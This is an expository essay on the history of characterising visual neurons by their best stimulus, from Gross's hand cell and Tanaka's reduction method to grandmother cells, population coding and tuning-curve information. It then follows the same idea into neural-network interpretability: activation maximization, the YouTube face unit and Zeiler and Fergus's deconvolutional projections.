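In his autobiographical essay, *Charles G. Gross*, Gross explained why he and his colleagues were ready to notice a hand cell. The Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski had predicted that the inferotemporal cortex would contain cells for faces, body parts and simple objects. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who ran Gross's department at MIT, often talked about patients who could no longer recognize faces after damage to the temporal lobe. Lettvin's laboratory was down the hall. Gross and his colleagues left the cell out of the draft of their first report, in 1969, but added it at Teuber's urging.

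These expectations helped them make a discovery but could also have influenced how they saw the row of shapes. Other effective stimuli suggested no such meaning. Gross recalled that oval toilet brushes often excited inferotemporal cells. One suggested explanation was that the experimenters all had beards, but he was still not sure of the reason.

By his account, nobody tried to replicate the findings or disputed them in print until 12 years after the first report. Perrett (2020) recalls in *Charlie Gross* that when he was a postgraduate in Berkeley in 1977, several prominent vision scientists said privately that they did not believe in a hand cell. They thought the cell responded to a vertical pattern repeating at 0.5 cycles per degree, which for a hand would mean one finger and one gap every 2°. Cells with such preferences were already well known in earlier visual areas.

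A hand with spread fingers fits both descriptions, so its place at the top of the ranking doesn't show which is right. The comparison of orientations in the 1972 paper is evidence against the stripes. The cell hardly responded to fingers pointing down, although they are as vertical and as evenly spaced as fingers pointing up. But that is one observation on one cell, and nobody had designed the comparison to test this idea.

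### Taking the best object apart

Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, did design such a test. The group, which included Gross, recorded from 151 cells over a wide part of the area. They tested each cell with slits, edges and bars, then with 14 standard objects: models of a head, a hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a snake and a spider, a furry monkey doll, and six brushes of different colours.

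When a cell seemed to prefer some of the objects, the group tried to isolate the part that drove its response. They showed photographs of the object, cutouts with the same outline, separate parts, and photographs cut into pieces and rearranged. A computer mixed the stimuli in random order and repeated each at least five times in each direction of movement. Because a cell's responsiveness drifts over time, the group compared only stimuli from the same block of trials.

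Of the 151 cells, 110 responded well enough to study, of which 66 were selective and 44 showed no clear preference. Only two cells responded best to hands and three to faces. But fourteen of the shape-sensitive cells did not respond to slits or bars, and the group would have classed them as unresponsive without the objects.

One of the two hand cells responded strongly to the model hand from the front and the back, and almost as strongly to a white cutout of it. A much smaller cutout of a monkey's hand also worked well. The cell did not respond to two grating-like cutouts with stripes spaced like fingers, or to a hand with the gaps between its fingers filled in. A rearranged photograph of the hand, which kept the colour and much of the detail but lost the shape, produced a small response. The grating result rules out regular stripes as a sufficient stimulus for this cell. It can't settle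 the question for the 1972 cell, which may have been of a different kind, since the new cell responded to hands in every orientation.

Desimone and colleagues still considered whether "hand" was the right name, since someone could argue that the cell responded to curved fingers at a certain spacing. They answered that the list of requirements was getting close to a description of a hand: four long spokes and a short one, all curved and joined to one end of a core, flesh-coloured and finely textured. Flesh colour and fine texture only strengthened the response, because white cutouts without skin texture worked nearly as well. The group kept "hand" as the most suitable description for the time being and allowed that someone might find a simpler feature.

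They used the same approach on the face cells, including 17 from a later search in a nearby fold of the cortex. In one cell, removing the eyes, the snout or the colour from a picture of a monkey's face reduced the response by about 40%, and rearranging the parts nearly eliminated it.

For 28 of the 66 selective cells, the group could find no feature or meaning shared by the objects that excited the cell, such as a brush and a hand, and none of the simple shapes, colours and textures they tried had any effect. They could rank the objects by how strongly each cell responded, but they could not name what the cell preferred. They left these cells unclassified, although they could easily have invented a label that covered both a brush and a hand.

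### Tanaka's reduction method

Keiji Tanaka's group in Japan made this kind of test into a standard procedure. *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (Tanaka, 1996) credits Gross's group with the idea of finding an effective object and then imitating it with cutouts. Tanaka's group edited images on a computer while recording from the cell.

1. Isolate the impulses of a single cell.
2. Show the monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, from different sides and in different orientations, and note which ones excite the cell.
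3. Film the effective objects, show the images on a monitor, and find the one that excites the cell most.
4. Simplify this image one step at a time and check the response after each step.
5. Take the simplest combination of features that still produces the maximal response as the cell's critical feature.
6. Alter the critical feature in various ways to see which changes weaken the response.

The first three steps are a search for the highest-ranked stimulus. For one cell, the search led to a view of a water bottle. The group then simplified the picture, averaging the response to each version over ten presentations and comparing it with the response to the bottle. They ended with a vertical ellipse that had a projection at the bottom. Many things besides a bottle should therefore excite this cell, so "water bottle" would have been a poor name for it.

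Of the objects in the routine set, another cell responded most strongly to a model of a pear. The pear was reduced to a rounded body with a rounded head sticking out towards ten o'clock, joined by a smooth, concave neck. Tanaka reports how further changes to the figure affected the cell's response.

| Change to the figure | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Only the body, or only the head | No response |
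| A square head instead of a round one | No response |
| The body cut in half | Fell by 51% |
| A neck with sharp corners | Fell by 78% |
| A straight neck | Fell by 85% |
| Only one side of the outline | No response |
| A head of different width or length | Little change |

Each row gives information that the pear's top ranking doesn't. The cell needs the head and the body together, so it isn't responding to round things in general. It is more sensitive to the shape of the neck than to the loss of half the body, which few people would guess from looking at a pear. The last row is equally important because it identifies a property that has little effect on the cell's response. A ranking alone leaves out these tests, which are the second step of Lettvin and colleagues' method.

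Tanaka presents the pear cell as one of the clearest cases. After studying hundreds of cells, his group concluded that most cells in this part of the cortex require moderately complex features to respond, such as a certain shape or a shape combined with a colour or texture. The outline alone was often not enough. When the group swapped light and dark in the critical feature, the response fell by more than half in 60% of the cells they tested. Replacing a solid shape with a line drawing had the same effect in 70%.

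The method can miss features that excite a cell. It begins with the single best object, so if a cell responds to two unrelated kinds of object, the method will find a critical feature from only one of them. The result can also depend on the order in which the experimenter simplifies the image. If either of two parts is enough to excite the cell fully, the part removed first will seem unnecessary, and the other will then seem essential. If none of the animal and plant models excites the cell strongly, the experimenter can only simplify a mediocre stimulus.

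Tanaka's group also tested many cells with one set of stimuli. They found the critical feature of a cell midway along the electrode's track, then made a set from that feature, rotated versions of it, and control stimuli that did not excite the cell. They showed this set to other cells along the track. A figure in Tanaka's review lists the effective stimuli for each recording site in order of effectiveness. A neuron viewer has a similar layout, with an ordered list for each of many units, all drawn from one stimulus set.

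When the track ran straight down through the cortex, the lists had many stimuli in common. The overlap might have come from the narrow choice of stimuli, since the group had built the set around one cell. Slanted tracks provided a check, because along them the same kind of set gave shared responses only over a short distance, about 0.4 mm on average. Some cells farther away responded to the stimuli that had been ineffective controls for the first cell, which shows that neighbouring cells do have similar preferences. Others responded to nothing in the set, so their lists were empty, and the group would have had to go back to the models of animals and plants to find out what excited them.

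## Objections in neuroscience to defining a cell by its best stimulus

Physiologists who agreed on which stimulus made a cell fire most could still disagree about what to call the cell. In 1964, Barlow, Hill and Levick described cells in the rabbit's retina that respond to one direction of movement. In a remark quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, they largely agreed with the ideas of Lettvin's group but added, "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units". Barlow himself had called some of the frog's cells "fly detectors" eleven years earlier.

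### What a prey detector would have to do

Experiments can test whether a name like "bug detector" is accurate. A detector specific to prey should fire for the things a frog tries to eat but not for the things it ignores or flees. The German physiologist Otto-Joachim Grüsser studied the retinal ganglion cells of frogs and toads and found that no type meets this criterion.

In experiments with cardboard dummies, a toad will try to catch a narrow strip that moves along its own length, as a worm does. Within limits, a longer strip works better, but if the strip moves sideways, a longer one works worse. The toad's response therefore depends on an object's shape in relation to its direction of movement. The toad's retinal ganglion cells respond to a strip moving sideways much as they respond to a square of the same height, so their firing does not reflect this relation. Some cells in the midbrain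 do distinguish the two directions. They depend on inhibition from a neighbouring area, and when researchers damaged that area, both the cells and the toads became less selective.

A toad may therefore have something like a prey detector, but in the midbrain rather than the retina. A ganglion cell can fire most for a small dark object without signalling that the object is food. Mollon (1977), in *Neural Analysis*, adds that physiologists had since found cells like Barlow's "fly detectors" in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates. Most of these animals do not live on flies, though the best stimulus for their cells may be similar.

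### The grandmother cell

The grandmother cell is the most extreme case of a cell that stands for one thing. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, defines it as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, such as a particular grandmother. Lettvin invented the term around 1969 for his students at MIT. In his story, a brain surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel, who then remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells.

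Konorski had proposed a similar idea in earnest in 1967, under the name "gnostic" neurons. He knew that Hubel and Wiesel had found more selective cells at each later stage of the visual cortex, and supposed that this continued until single cells represented faces or hands. He also knew of patients who could no longer recognize one category of things after a brain injury. According to Gross, Barlow thought that one cell could not represent everything about a percept, and proposed that a small number of cells do it together. He called them "cardinal" cells because cardinals rank below the pope and are more numerous.

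The main alternative is population coding, in which the pattern of activity across many cells represents the stimulus. In colour vision, for example, each of the eye's three types of colour receptor responds to a wide range of wavelengths, so one receptor's response is ambiguous, but the three responses together distinguish many colours. In a population that represents a grandmother, one cell might respond to wrinkles, another to white hair and a third to several old women.

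How fully a best stimulus describes a cell depends on which of these theories is correct. A grandmother cell responds only to its best stimulus, so that stimulus describes it completely. In a population code, a cell responds to a range of stimuli with varying strength, and its weaker responses also carry information, so the best stimulus is only a partial description.

Face cells turned out to be closer to the second case. According to Gross, even the most selective of them usually respond to a variety of faces, though more weakly to some than to others. *Functions of the Primate Temporal Lobe Cortical Visual Areas* (Rolls, 2000) shows the responses of one such neuron to 23 faces and 45 other natural images. The neuron fired fast for a few images and at intermediate rates for more, and its rate hardly changed for many. Rolls describes the distribution of firing rates in such cells as roughly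 exponential. If it were exactly exponential, about two thirds of the cell's impulses would come in response to images outside the top tenth.

Rolls measures how widely a cell responds with an index called sparseness,

a = (mean firing rate)² / (mean of the squared firing rates).

If a cell either fires at a fixed rate or does not fire, *a* is the share of stimuli that excite it. A grandmother cell would have a value close to zero. The average for the cells in this experiment was 0.65, or 0.33 after subtracting each cell's resting rate.

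He also compared the information carried by single cells and by groups. Identifying one of 20 equally likely faces takes log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. One neuron supplied about 0.34 bits on average, and the total rose almost in proportion to the number of neurons until it approached this limit of 4.32 bits. By extrapolation, 15 such neurons could distinguish 192 faces with 50% accuracy, and 35 could distinguish 49,152. Every five additional neurons multiply the number of faces by four, whereas five more grandmother cells would add at most five faces. These figures assume the best possible decoding and neurons already known to carry information about faces. If face cells make up 5% of the neurons in the area, a random sample would have to be 20 times as large.

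None of this rules out grandmother cells elsewhere in the brain. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But no experiment can establish that a cell responds to nothing else. Suppose a cell responds to one in every 200 people and things that its owner knows, or about 50 if the owner knows 10,000. If an experimenter shows pictures of 100 of these people and things, the chance that at least one excites the cell is 39%, and the chance that exactly one does is 30%. So about three quarters of such cells that respond at all will seem to respond to a single thing.

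### Removing the cells that respond only to trees

Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels (2001), in *Encoding of Categories by Noncategory-Specific Neurons in the Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested how much highly selective cells contribute to a population. They analysed recordings from 219 neurons, made while a macaque sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. The two sets, of about 200 pictures each, were matched for size and brightness, and the non-trees included flowers and ferns.

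Thomas and French (2016) report in *Grandmother cells* that some neurons responded to only one of the two categories. If someone had ranked the pictures by how strongly a tree neuron responded to them, every picture at the top would have shown a tree. But no category-selective neuron responded to all the pictures in its category. The average sparseness of these neurons was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for all the recorded neurons. As a label for a tree neuron, "tree" would therefore have had perfect precision but a poor hit rate.

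The researchers fed the neurons' responses to a Kohonen network, a learning program that groups similar patterns, and used its output to judge whether the monkey had seen a tree. They were right 83% of the time on average. Accuracy did not fall significantly when they left out the 57 category-selective neurons. It fell sharply when they instead left out 49 neurons that responded to both categories but preferred one. Thomas and French explain that the response of each broadly tuned neuron makes one category somewhat more probable for any picture, and that many such weak indications together give a reliable answer. The selective neurons were silent for most pictures, and their responses probably overlapped too little to cover the whole category.

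The researchers excluded the selective neurons only from the analysis, so their result shows that the remaining neurons carried enough information to sort the pictures. The monkey's brain may still have used the selective ones. Thomas and French go further and argue that grandmother cells, if they exist, have little or no effect on recognition. They imagine a machine that chooses a meal for each customer and has a small light whose colour always matches the choice, though the machine would serve the same meals without the light.

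They also point out that they know of no patient who has lost the ability to recognize one familiar person or thing and nothing else. A review of 79 cases found that injuries mostly affect broad categories, such as living things. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if the cells for one grandmother are scattered among cells for other people, hardly any injury will destroy all of them and spare the rest.

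### Small changes and the slope of the tuning curve

Even for a cell with a single smooth tuning curve, the best stimulus is not always the one about which the cell is most informative. Suppose that a cell responds to tilted bars at the rate

f(x) = 50 exp(−x² / 2σ²), with σ = 20°,

where x is the distance from the preferred tilt. The rate peaks at 50 impulses a second, and σ is the width of the curve. Suppose also that the number of impulses in one second follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean, f.

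If the tilt changes by a small amount δ, the expected count changes by about f′δ, where f′ is the slope of the curve. Whether an observer can notice this depends on how large it is compared with the chance variation in the count. Dividing the square of the change by the variance gives δ²f′²/f. The factor f′²/f is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how well a response distinguishes a value from others close to it. For this curve f′ = −xf/σ², so

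f′²/f = x²f/σ⁴.

The information is zero at the peak, where x is zero. Farther from the peak, x² grows but f shrinks, and their product is largest at x = √2σ, about 28° from the preferred tilt.

| Distance from preferred tilt | Impulses per second | Slope (impulses per second per degree) | f′²/f | Change in tilt equal to one standard deviation of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
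| 10° | 44.1 | 1.10 | 0.028 | 6.0° |
| 20° | 30.3 | 1.52 | 0.076 | 3.6° |
| 28.3° | 18.4 | 1.30 | 0.092 | 3.3° |
| 40° | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.068 | 3.8° |
| 60° | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.012 | 8.9° |

The last column uses the slope at each point. At the peak, a change of 5° in either direction lowers the rate only from 50 to 48.5, while chance varies the count by about 7. The curve is steepest at 20°, but the information is greatest farther from the peak because the count varies less there. If the cell also fires at random when there is no bar, the most informative tilt is closer to 20°, but the information at the peak is still zero.

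The most useful cells of this kind for telling a bar tilted at 40° from one at 42° would be those that prefer tilts of about 12° or 68°. Someone who knew only the cells' best stimuli would probably credit those that prefer 40°.

Mollon describes an effect in human vision that also depends on cells responding below their maximum. After looking at a striped pattern for about a minute, people see other patterns as finer or coarser than they are. The distortion is greatest when the stripe widths of the two patterns differ by a factor of about 1.4 to 2. Stripes of the original width look fainter but no finer or coarser. This makes sense if the brain judges width by which cells are most active. Prolonged viewing weakens the responses of the cells that respond to the first pattern, so a similar pattern produces lopsided activity, with its peak shifted away from those cells. This peak across many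 cells differs from a cell's best stimulus, which is found by comparing one cell's responses to many stimuli.

Defenders of the best stimulus can reply that animals often need to know whether something is there, and that a cell's peak response matters most for this. Suppose the cell in the table is silent when no bar is present and an observer watches it for a tenth of a second. A bar at the preferred tilt produces five impulses on average, and the chance of none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A bar 28° away produces 1.84 on average, and the chance of none is 16%, so the observer would miss this second bar more than 20 times as often.

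Parker and Newsome give an early example of this kind of measurement. In 1947, Hartline and colleagues showed weak flashes to a horseshoe crab's eye and recorded from one nerve fibre. They counted a flash as detected if the fibre fired at least one impulse, then repeated the calculation with thresholds of two and three. The share of flashes detected rose with brightness in much the same way as it does for human observers. Many cells fire without a stimulus, so a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one misses faint flashes.

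Barlow's certainty theory concerns tasks in which a feature is either present or absent. Naming a cell after its best stimulus fits that theory well, but the name is less apt if later cells use the response to compare similar stimuli. The tuning curve describes only how stimuli affect the cell, so it does not show whether later cells use the response to detect a feature or to compare stimuli.

### Bar detectors in a network that never saw a bar

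The cells Hubel and Wiesel studied responded best to bars and edges, and many researchers assumed that these cells detected the boundaries of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, challenged this inference with a small artificial network trained to determine how a surface curves from its shading.

*Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) gives an earlier account of the project. The network had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. Each input unit responded to a contrast between the centre and the surround of a small patch, like the cells Kuffler had found in the cat's retina. The training set contained 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces, lit from different directions. After each image, a learning algorithm adjusted the connections slightly to bring the output units closer to the correct curvatures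 and directions. After about 40,000 presentations, the correlation between the network's outputs and the correct values averaged 0.9.

The researchers chose the task and the input and output units, but the algorithm determined the properties of the hidden units. Most hidden units developed elongated receptive fields with excitatory and inhibitory regions, similar to the ones Hubel and Wiesel had mapped. A physiologist would have taken these units for bar or edge detectors, but the training images contained no sharp edges, and the task did not require detecting any.

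To learn what the hidden units contributed, Sejnowski and Lehky looked at their connections to the output units. Some hidden units mainly affected outputs for the direction in which the surface curves most. Others distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones and had little influence on direction. A few had round receptive fields and helped separate the larger of a surface's two main curvatures from the smaller. The researchers called the pattern of a unit's effects on later units its "projective field", by analogy with the receptive field.

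The researchers also tested the output units with bars of light, as a physiologist would. All of the units were tuned to the bar's tilt, and they were also sensitive to its length, like some cells in the visual cortex. An experimenter who knew only these results could have named the units after bars of a certain tilt and length, although the researchers had trained the units to represent curvature.

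Ranking other stimuli would not have solved the problem. The top-ranked images from the network's own training set would all have been shaded surfaces. That is closer to the right answer, but only because the set contained nothing else. Neither ranking includes the connections that distinguish a unit for direction from a unit for convexity.

The network shows that cells with these receptive fields could compute curvature, but not that cells in the visual cortex do. Receptive fields alone are therefore not enough to identify boundary detectors. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing real cells with curved surfaces, and they regarded their network as a small part of a much more complex system. They also allowed that some hidden units might work in combinations that nobody would notice by examining them one at a time.

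Parker and Newsome argue that a biological neuron's selectivity does not by itself establish that it has a role in perception. They would also want to know, for example, whether chance variations in the cell's firing predict what the animal reports, whether stimulating the cell changes the report, and whether removing it and others like it impairs perception.

### Which cells and stimuli experimenters chose

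Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who build computational models of vision, raised a broader objection in their 2005 paper *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* V1, also called the striate cortex, is where Hubel and Wiesel had worked, and by 2005 it was among the most thoroughly studied parts of the brain. But Olshausen and Field argued that much of the evidence came from an unrepresentative selection of cells and stimuli.

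In lecture slides on the same argument, Olshausen describes the usual approach as recording from one neuron at a time while showing simple, controlled stimuli, such as bars, spots and gratings. He lists five problems with the resulting view of V1: biased sampling of neurons, biased stimuli, biased theories, the dependence of cells on one another and on context, and the possibility that cells behave differently in natural conditions.

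Sampling bias begins with the electrode, which most easily picks up neurons with large electrical signals. Hubel and Wiesel had already warned that their electrodes might miss quiet cells. Suppose the average firing rates of the cells in an area follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one impulse a second, and an experimenter notices only the cells that fire faster than that mean. The sample will include 37% of the cells, and their mean rate will be two impulses a second. The experimenter will overestimate how active the area is and learn nothing about the other 63% of its cells.

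The choice of stimuli can make this worse. An experimenter who searches for cells by moving a bar in front of the animal, and moves on when no cell responds, will collect cells that respond to bars. The best stimulus identified for each cell may be correct, but the collection cannot show that the area as a whole responds to bars, because cells with other preferences had little chance of being included.

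A later survey at the Allen Institute for Brain Science covered about 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, including many with weak responses. According to Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds*, less than 10% of them behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the rest responded reliably to something, but in more specialized ways than the model predicts. The others did not respond reliably to any stimulus tested. Saskia de Vries, who helped lead the study, told Technology Networks in *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* that the earlier research was not a big mistake, but that the cells it described are a very small fraction of those in the cortex. The figure may not apply to the cats and monkeys in the classic experiments.

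### Averaging over all the impulses

Physiologists already had a method that relies less on guessing the right stimulus. In spike-triggered averaging, the experimenter shows a long series of random patterns, notes which pattern came just before each impulse ("spike"), and averages these patterns. If the cell fires nᵢ impulses in response to pattern sᵢ, the result is

average = Σ nᵢsᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

Every response counts in proportion to its size, so a pattern that produces two impulses counts a third as much as one that produces six. A search for the best stimulus keeps only the pattern that produces six.

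A small example shows what the weaker responses add. A cell is shown patterns of three patches, each light (+1) or dark (−1). The cell fires 3 + 2 × left + middle impulses and ignores the right patch.

| Left | Middle | Impulses, whether the right patch is light or dark |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 6 |
| Light | Dark | 4 |
| Dark | Light | 2 |
| Dark | Dark | 0 |

If the experimenter shows all eight patterns equally often, the response-weighted average of the left patch is (6 + 4 − 2 − 0)/12, or 0.67. For the middle patch it is (6 − 4 + 2 − 0)/12, or 0.33, and for the right patch it is zero. These averages have the same 2:1:0 ratio as the patches' effects on the cell. The best stimulus has light on the left and in the middle, which doesn't reveal that the left patch matters twice as much. Two patterns that differ only in the right patch tie for the highest response. In a real experiment,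 one of them would rank first by chance, and an experimenter who kept only that one might think the right patch mattered too.

Averaging the stimuli that a cell responds to can also hide what drives it. Many cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge whichever side of it is light. For such a cell, each pattern and its negative cancel, so the average is a uniform grey, whereas the single best stimulus would at least show an edge. If a cell responds to two unrelated patterns, the average may resemble neither.

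The method also requires stimuli that an experimenter can meaningfully average. Random patches work because each patch stays in the same place in every pattern. Photographs of hands in different positions would average to a blur, and random patches are unlikely to excite a cell that responds only to something as specific as a hand. Researchers can still rank stimuli that they can't meaningfully average, as Gross and colleagues did with their paper shapes.

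## Ranked images enter neural-network research, 2009 to 2014

An artificial network removes most of the limits on time and access that shaped single-cell recording. Its units do not tire or drift, and a researcher can run a whole collection of images through it and record every unit at once. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) discussed one seemingly obvious use of this freedom, ranking real images, in a single paragraph of *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, but they chose a different method.

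Researchers wanted to see what units beyond a network's first layer compute. A first-layer unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results, so its weights, displayed as a picture, show the pattern it responds to. Units in later layers receive the outputs of other units instead of pixels, so their weights do not form a picture.

Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the pattern that activates a unit most could be a good first description of what the unit does. The simplest way to find one was to take the training or test images with the highest activations, but then someone had to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them to find what they had in common. It was also possible that only some parts of an image contributed to the high activation, and these were hard to pick out by eye. Erhan and colleagues added that they had "needlessly" restricted the search to images from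 a dataset.

### Building an input instead of finding one

Their alternative, activation maximization, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. A program looks for

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where a(x) is the unit's activation and the norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without a limit on the norm, the program could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme.

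Suppose a first-layer unit takes only two pixels as input, with weights 3 and 4. Among images with a norm of 10, the best is (6, 8), which has the same proportions as the weights and gives an activation of 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. If a dataset contains only the images (10, 0) and (0, 10), their activations are 30 and 40. The image (0, 10) ranks first, and someone who looked only at that image might conclude that the first pixel doesn't matter.

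Later layers have no such formula, so the program searches for a maximum in small steps. It starts from random pixels, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it. After each step, it rescales the image to the average norm of the dataset. It stops when the activation hardly rises.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network, trained without labels on 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits or 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural photographs. For each unit they started from nine random images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit could easily have had many separate peaks. They also showed the network the pattern built for each unit and recorded how all the other units responded. Most patterns were fairly specific to their own unit, which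 a list of top-activating exemplars for one unit can't show.

Activation maximization stopped producing the same image from different starting points when the researchers enlarged the photographic patches to 20 × 20 pixels. They suspected that the method had worked before because the smaller images were so simple. In larger networks, according to Nguyen and colleagues, activation maximization without further constraints often produces images that people cannot interpret. One image built for a classifier's "bell pepper" output looked like fine-grained noise, but the network classified it as a bell pepper. Researchers therefore added penalties for noise, extreme pixel values or unnatural colours. The penalties make the images easier to recognize, but a viewer can't easily tell how much of the result comes from the unit and how much from the penalties.

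A unit may not have a single meaning even when optimization produces the same image from every starting point. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a later-layer unit for which optimization always produced the same mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

Ranked photographs were also easier for people to use than synthetic images. Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict a channel's activations after seeing images that activate it strongly. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with photographs. The study tested one popular method of generating synthetic images, so a better method might close the gap.

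### Faces and cats in unlabelled video

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used both ranking and optimization on a much larger network, with nine layers and a billion connections. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores, using one unlabelled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was a sparse autoencoder that learned to reconstruct images, rather than another network's activations, under a penalty that favoured sparse activity.

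The researchers wanted to know whether such a network would develop a unit for faces, much as the grandmother-cell conjecture supposes for the brain. They therefore started with faces and searched for the unit that best separated them from other things, rather than picking a unit and looking for what activated it.

Their test set had 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest showed objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation. They counted an image as a face if the unit's activation was on the face side of the threshold, and kept the most accurate threshold.

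| What classified the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without frames in which a program found faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches, used as simple filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

Choosing the best unit and threshold on the test images makes the accuracy somewhat higher than it would be on new images. But the untrained network, evaluated the same way, reached only 67.0%, so most of the improvement over guessing came from training. The lower result without faces in the training frames suggests that the unit learned from faces in particular, not just from images in general.

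After finding this unit, Le and colleagues displayed the 48 test images that activated it most, together with an image built by optimization. They took both as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of a face. They used two methods because a ranking may pick up noise, while optimization may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

The top 48 images could all be faces even though an accuracy of 81.7% means the unit made about 6,770 errors, or 141 for every image shown. If all of these errors were missed faces, the unit would have detected only 48% of the faces. If all of them were false alarms, 34% of the images it classed as faces would have shown something else.

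False alarms would be a greater problem in the videos, where faces were rarer. A face-detection program found faces in fewer than 3% of patches sampled from the training frames. If 3% of patches showed faces and the unit misclassified 18.3% of faces and the same share of non-faces, only about 12% of the patches above the threshold would show a face.

The researchers also measured the unit's response as they shifted and rescaled ten pictures of faces, and as heads turned in ten other sequences. The average response was robust to these changes, so it did not depend on one particular size or view.

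Other units separated cats' faces from other images with about 75% accuracy and human bodies with about 77%, where guessing would again give 64.8%. The top images for the body unit were all black and white, which is not evidence about the unit because every picture in that test set was black and white. A reader who saw only the top images could not have known this.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

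Lettvin and colleagues had tested in the frog which changes leave a unit's response the same, but a single optimal image doesn't show this. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, a Stanford project page, therefore shows both the input that activates a unit most and the changes to that input that barely affect the activation. Researchers find these changes by measuring how sharply the activation falls in each direction from its peak. If it falls slowly in some direction, the unit is nearly invariant to that change.

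Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that the curvature around a single activation peak poorly captures the complex invariances of units in higher layers. Turning a dog's head from front to side, for example, changes thousands of pixels in ways that no single direction can describe. They went back to real images, which show some of this variation directly, and added a way to trace an activation to the pixels that caused it.

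Their network had eight layers and learned from 1.3 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Most of its convolutional layers performed three operations that matter here. Filters turn the layer's input into maps of numbers, a rectifier replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small region of a map. Zeiler and Fergus attached a "deconvolutional network" that goes through these operations in reverse:

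1. Run an image through the network. Wherever pooling occurs, store the position of the largest number in each region.
2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each number back at its stored position, with zeros in the rest of the region.
4. Rectify the result by replacing negative numbers with zero.
5. Apply the transposed filters. On the way up, a filter combines several numbers into one. Its transposed version spreads one number over the layer below, using the same weights.
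6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels.

For example, suppose a filter runs along a row of five pixels with brightnesses 0, 3, 1, 0 and 2, and subtracts from each pixel the one to its right, so that it responds where brightness falls. The filter gives −3, 2, 1 and −2, which the rectifier turns into 0, 2, 1 and 0. Pooling then keeps the larger value in each pair, 2 and 1, and stores their positions, which are second and third.

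Tracing the activation of 2 begins with setting the other activation to zero and undoing the pooling, which gives 0, 2, 0, 0. Rectifying changes nothing, and the transposed filter then adds 2 to the second pixel and subtracts 2 from the third, giving 0, 2, −2, 0, 0. This result shows a light pixel next to a dark one, where the brightness fell from 3 to 1. The bright fifth pixel is absent because it did not contribute to the chosen activation.

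Without the stored position, one would have to split the 2 evenly between the two places in its region. The result would be 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, which blurs the edge and puts the light in the wrong place. *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) reports a similar effect in whole images. With max pooling, the projection showed many edges of the original image, but with average pooling it had no recognizable structure.

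Much of the detail in a projection therefore comes from the image. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this, noting that a projection resembles a small piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by how much they contribute to the activation. It does not show what the unit would respond to in general.

### Nine projections beside nine patches

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected channels in layers 2 to 5, took each channel's nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation images, and projected each activation separately. They placed the nine projections next to the image patches that had caused the activations.

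Zeiler and Fergus showed each channel's nine strongest activations instead of one because comparing their projections reveals which variations the channel tolerates. In layer 5, for example, a channel might respond to dogs in quite different poses. The single strongest activation can also be an unstable guide. When Zeiler and Fergus followed it during training, its projection sometimes changed suddenly because a different image now produced the strongest activation. These are good reasons to show several activations, but they don't explain the choice of nine.

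The patches show what was in the images, and they vary more than the projections, which show the part of each patch that mattered. In one layer-5 channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the patches would probably have looked for a connection between the objects in the foreground. The patches are still useful alongside the projections because they show more of the variety of scenes in which the channel responds to grass.

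The display addresses the difficulties that Erhan and colleagues had seen in ranked images. It shows a fixed set of nine images without combining them and marks the parts that contribute to the activation. The viewer still has to decide what the images have in common.

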